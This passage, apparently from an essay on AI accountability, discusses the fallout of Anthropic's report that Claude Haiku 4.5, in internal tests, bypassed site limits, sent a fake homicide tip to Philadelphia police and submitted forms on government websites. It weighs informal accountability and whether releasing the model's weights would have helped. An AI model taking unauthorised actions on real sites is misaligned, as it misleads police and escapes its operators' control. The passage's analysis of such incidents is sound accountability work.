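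Publishing the report in October had consequences. Philadelphia police officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing how it trains Claude, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). By Bovens's definition this was informal accountability, but it depended on the company's decision to publish.

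Publishing Claude's weights or architecture would not have shortened the delay, because the evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts and the police website's records, which are not part of the model. Researchers with the weights might have discovered beforehand that Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to submit forms unless someone forbids it, but the model was already on sale, so they could also have found this by giving it a browser and a practice website.
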